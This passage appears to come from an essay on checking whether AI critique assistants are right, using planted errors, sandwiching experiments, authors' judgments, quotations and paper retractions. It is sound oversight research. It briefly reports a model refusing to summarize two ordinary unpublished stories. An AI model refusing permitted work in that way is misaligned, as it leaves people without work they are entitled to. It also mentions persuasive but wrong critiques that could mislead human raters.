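Litvak spread his planted errors evenly across categories and says he doesn't know how common each category is in real papers. One could estimate this by dividing the number of natural errors a system finds in a category by the share of planted errors it catches there. If it caught 10% of the planted errors, the estimate would be ten times the number of natural errors it found. But this assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and it can't work for a category of errors that no system catches.

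### Judges who know more than the raters

Researchers can also check raters against someone who understands the text better. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task that a language model does better than most people but worse than experts, so the model is "sandwiched" between the two groups. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, including anything the experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end, to judge how well the non-experts did.

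Researchers could test a critique assistant by having crowd workers use it to judge summaries of medical articles while physicians judge the same summaries without seeing its critiques. Suppose the workers agree with a physician on 60% of summaries without the assistant and 75% with it, and two physicians agree with each other on 85%. The assistant has then closed 15 points of the 25-point gap between workers and physicians. The comparison between two physicians is necessary because a worker can hardly be expected to agree with a physician more often than another physician does.

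*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) similarly describes the measure as the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. A persuasive but wrong critique would raise an acceptance rate, but it would also widen this gap. The measure works only if the experts judge the texts before reading the critiques, since the critiques could persuade them too.

Bowman and colleagues found that people could benefit from a model's help on two existing sets of questions. In two later studies, described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a model's answers with different kinds of assistance. Those who received the new kinds did no better overall than those who simply consulted the model. The result was the same in the second study, where the researchers recruited more committed participants and let them search the internet. Participants may still have found the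 assistance convincing, so comparing their judgments with correct answers is more useful than asking them whether it helped.

The method depends on the experts' accuracy, and the physicians in HealthBench and the summarization experts in *SummEval* often disagreed. Expert verdicts are better evidence when the experts are known to be accurate on similar texts. Researchers can check this by planting flaws in such texts and seeing whether the experts find them.

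### Writers as judges of their own stories

The writer of a story may be the best-informed judge of its summary. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine experienced writers who supplied 25 unpublished stories, so the models couldn't have seen the stories, or discussions of them, during training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarized the stories, though Claude refused two, and each writer judged the summaries of their own work. The writers took five to ten minutes per story, while the researchers took 60 to 90 minutes when they tried it themselves.

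A writer's knowledge is most useful when a story only implies what happens. At the end of one story, the line "The cold settled into me" hints that the narrator has died on a mountain summit. A summary said the narrator had decided to stay there. A crowd worker could easily accept this, but the writer knew the narrator had not chosen to stay.

The writers marked 104 errors of fact, 104 interpretations that the story didn't support, and 66 problems of coherence. They gave only 27% of the summaries the top mark for faithfulness, while Claude gave it to 85% of the same summaries. The writers' judgments suggest that Claude was far too lenient, even if another language model might have agreed with it.

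Knowing the story didn't make the writers thorough, however. They first rated each summary from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, where 4 meant everything was correct. Most of them then went back and highlighted errors. In the summaries they had rated 4, they marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors. They had either overlooked these errors on the first reading or thought them too small to count.

Only one writer judged each story, so there was no second opinion. A writer also knows what they meant to put in the story, which may differ from what they wrote. If careful readers can't tell that the narrator dies, it would be unfair to fault a summary for missing it. The writer also isn't the only authority on how to interpret the story. One writer praised a summary for an analysis they had not thought of.

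### When nobody knows more

Expert and author judgments depend on someone who understands the text better than the raters do and can recognize a flaw the assistant has found. If that person misses the flaw, the assistant's correct critique counts as a mistake. OpenAI's abandoned test, which used five unassisted people as the standard, had this weakness.

McAleese and colleagues expect that even experienced experts will soon be unable to judge models' work reliably. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. AI reviewers did better than the best human reviewers in some respects, though they also had recurring weaknesses. Where they did better, it is hard to say who could serve as the expert in a sandwiching experiment. Scientists might still be able to check a criticism they wouldn't have thought of, but the experiment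 would rely on this without testing it.

For most texts, the writer can't provide evidence about whether a criticism is right. The writer may be unavailable, and if a language model wrote a long answer, no person has private knowledge of what the answer was supposed to say.

Researchers can create an artificial gap between raters and judges by giving the raters less time or information, as Wen and colleagues did with their three-minute limit. Such an experiment can show whether an assistant makes up for a lack of time, but concluding that it would also make up for a lack of understanding requires a further inference, especially for texts that nobody fully understands.

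### Critiques that quote the source

A critique can also include evidence that its reader can check. For example, a critic who claims that soldiers took a girl's father, not her mother, could quote the relevant sentence from the story. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the story. The rater still has to judge whether it contradicts the summary, but anyone who doubts that judgment can compare the two themselves.

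To show that a criticism is right, a quotation has to come from the source, not just from the text being criticized. CriticGPT attached its comments to quoted parts of the code it was criticizing, which shows where the alleged bug is but not that it is a bug. The same is true of OpenAIReview, the system that did best in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Each of its comments quotes a passage of the paper under review and explains what is supposedly wrong with it.

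Nguyen and colleagues made OpenAIReview available online and collected votes on its comments, which quote the text they criticize. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. The most common reason for a dislike, given for 109 of the 283, was that the comment described a problem that didn't exist. A language model assigned these reasons, and the researchers checked a sample. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes can't show how often the system was wrong. The researchers also had no version without quotations for comparison. Still, the false alarms show that a system can quote a passage and describe a problem that the passage doesn't have.

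Even a genuine quotation from the source can support a false critique. For example, GPT-4 could have supported its false claim about Hope's curse in *STORYSUMM* by quoting only her words "cursed my father". A quotation is strong evidence when the rest of the source can't change its meaning, as when it gives the number of coins in a trade, and weaker otherwise.

Quotations are also less useful for showing that a passage never mentions something, because no single sentence can prove that. When the criticism is that a summary left something out, a quotation can show only that the source contains it. For example, a quotation can prove that the king is "Minecraft Steve", but raters still have to decide whether the summary should have mentioned the game.

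### Corrections and retractions

If a reader reports a mistake in a published paper and its authors then correct or retract the paper, that is good evidence that the reader was right. Authors have a reason to defend their work, so they are less likely than a paid rater to accept a criticism just because it sounds convincing.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used authors' admissions of error to build a test called SPOT. They started with authors' notes on withdrawn papers and comments from PubPeer, a website where readers can report errors anonymously. Filtering for recent papers and specific errors left 273 candidates. They kept only errors that the original authors had acknowledged and that people could find in the paper itself. The final set had 91 errors from 83 papers. Of these errors, 59 had led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

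| Kind of error in SPOT | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong equation or proof | 37 |
| Duplicated or manipulated figure | 27 |
| Data that don't match between text, tables and figures | 18 |
| Statistical reporting | 4 |
| Mislabeled material | 3 |
| Missing controls or misreported procedure | 2 |

The first three kinds make up 90% of the list. These errors are hard for authors to deny because a reader can point to them in a line or a picture. The list has no paper that its authors corrected because the argument was badly organized, and missing content rarely appears, apart from missing controls.

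The list also can't show that other criticisms are wrong. Son and colleagues count any error that a model reports as a false alarm if it isn't among the 91. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21.1% of the listed errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported counted as correct. They defend the rule by saying that real but unlisted errors seem very unlikely, based on their case studies. *To Err Is Human* gives reason to doubt this. Its checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper, while SPOT lists about 1.1 per paper. Many of those mistakes may be trivial or false, and the papers come from a different mix of fields. But authors don't correct every error, and some errors have never been reported to them.

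Xi and colleagues point out other problems with using withdrawn papers. The withdrawal note often doesn't identify the exact error, and the paper may have other errors.

Corrections are also slow, and they hardly exist for summaries and student essays. A newspaper may correct an article, but this doesn't show that a summary misrepresented the article as it first appeared. Corrections are more useful for testing whether an assistant, given an old paper, finds errors that its authors later admitted. But the assistant's training data may include the correction, which is why Son and colleagues used only recent papers.

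### Which flaws the evidence reaches

False statements are the easiest flaws to confirm because readers can check them against the source or the facts. It is often unclear what would confirm that an essay's structure is weak. Nguyen and colleagues planted circular arguments and proofs with missing cases, which are wrong by the rules of logic, but few essays have to follow rules that strict. A researcher who swaps two paragraphs of an essay knows what changed, but still needs readers to say whether the essay got worse.

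| Evidence | False statement | Missing content | Weak structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Strong, if the change clearly made the text false | Shows what somebody removed, but not always that the text needed it | Strong for broken logic, weak for poor organization |
| Better-informed judge | Strong, if the judge is accurate on similar texts | Useful, but experts differ about what matters | Weak, because experts often disagree |
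| Author of the source | Strong, including for events the source only implies | Shows what the author considers important | Useful, but the author may fill gaps from memory |
| Quotation from the source | Strong for contradictions, weak when the source is silent | Proves that the source contains the fact, but not that the summary needs it | Weak |
| Correction or retraction | Strong, but slow and mostly limited to published work | Rare | Very rare |
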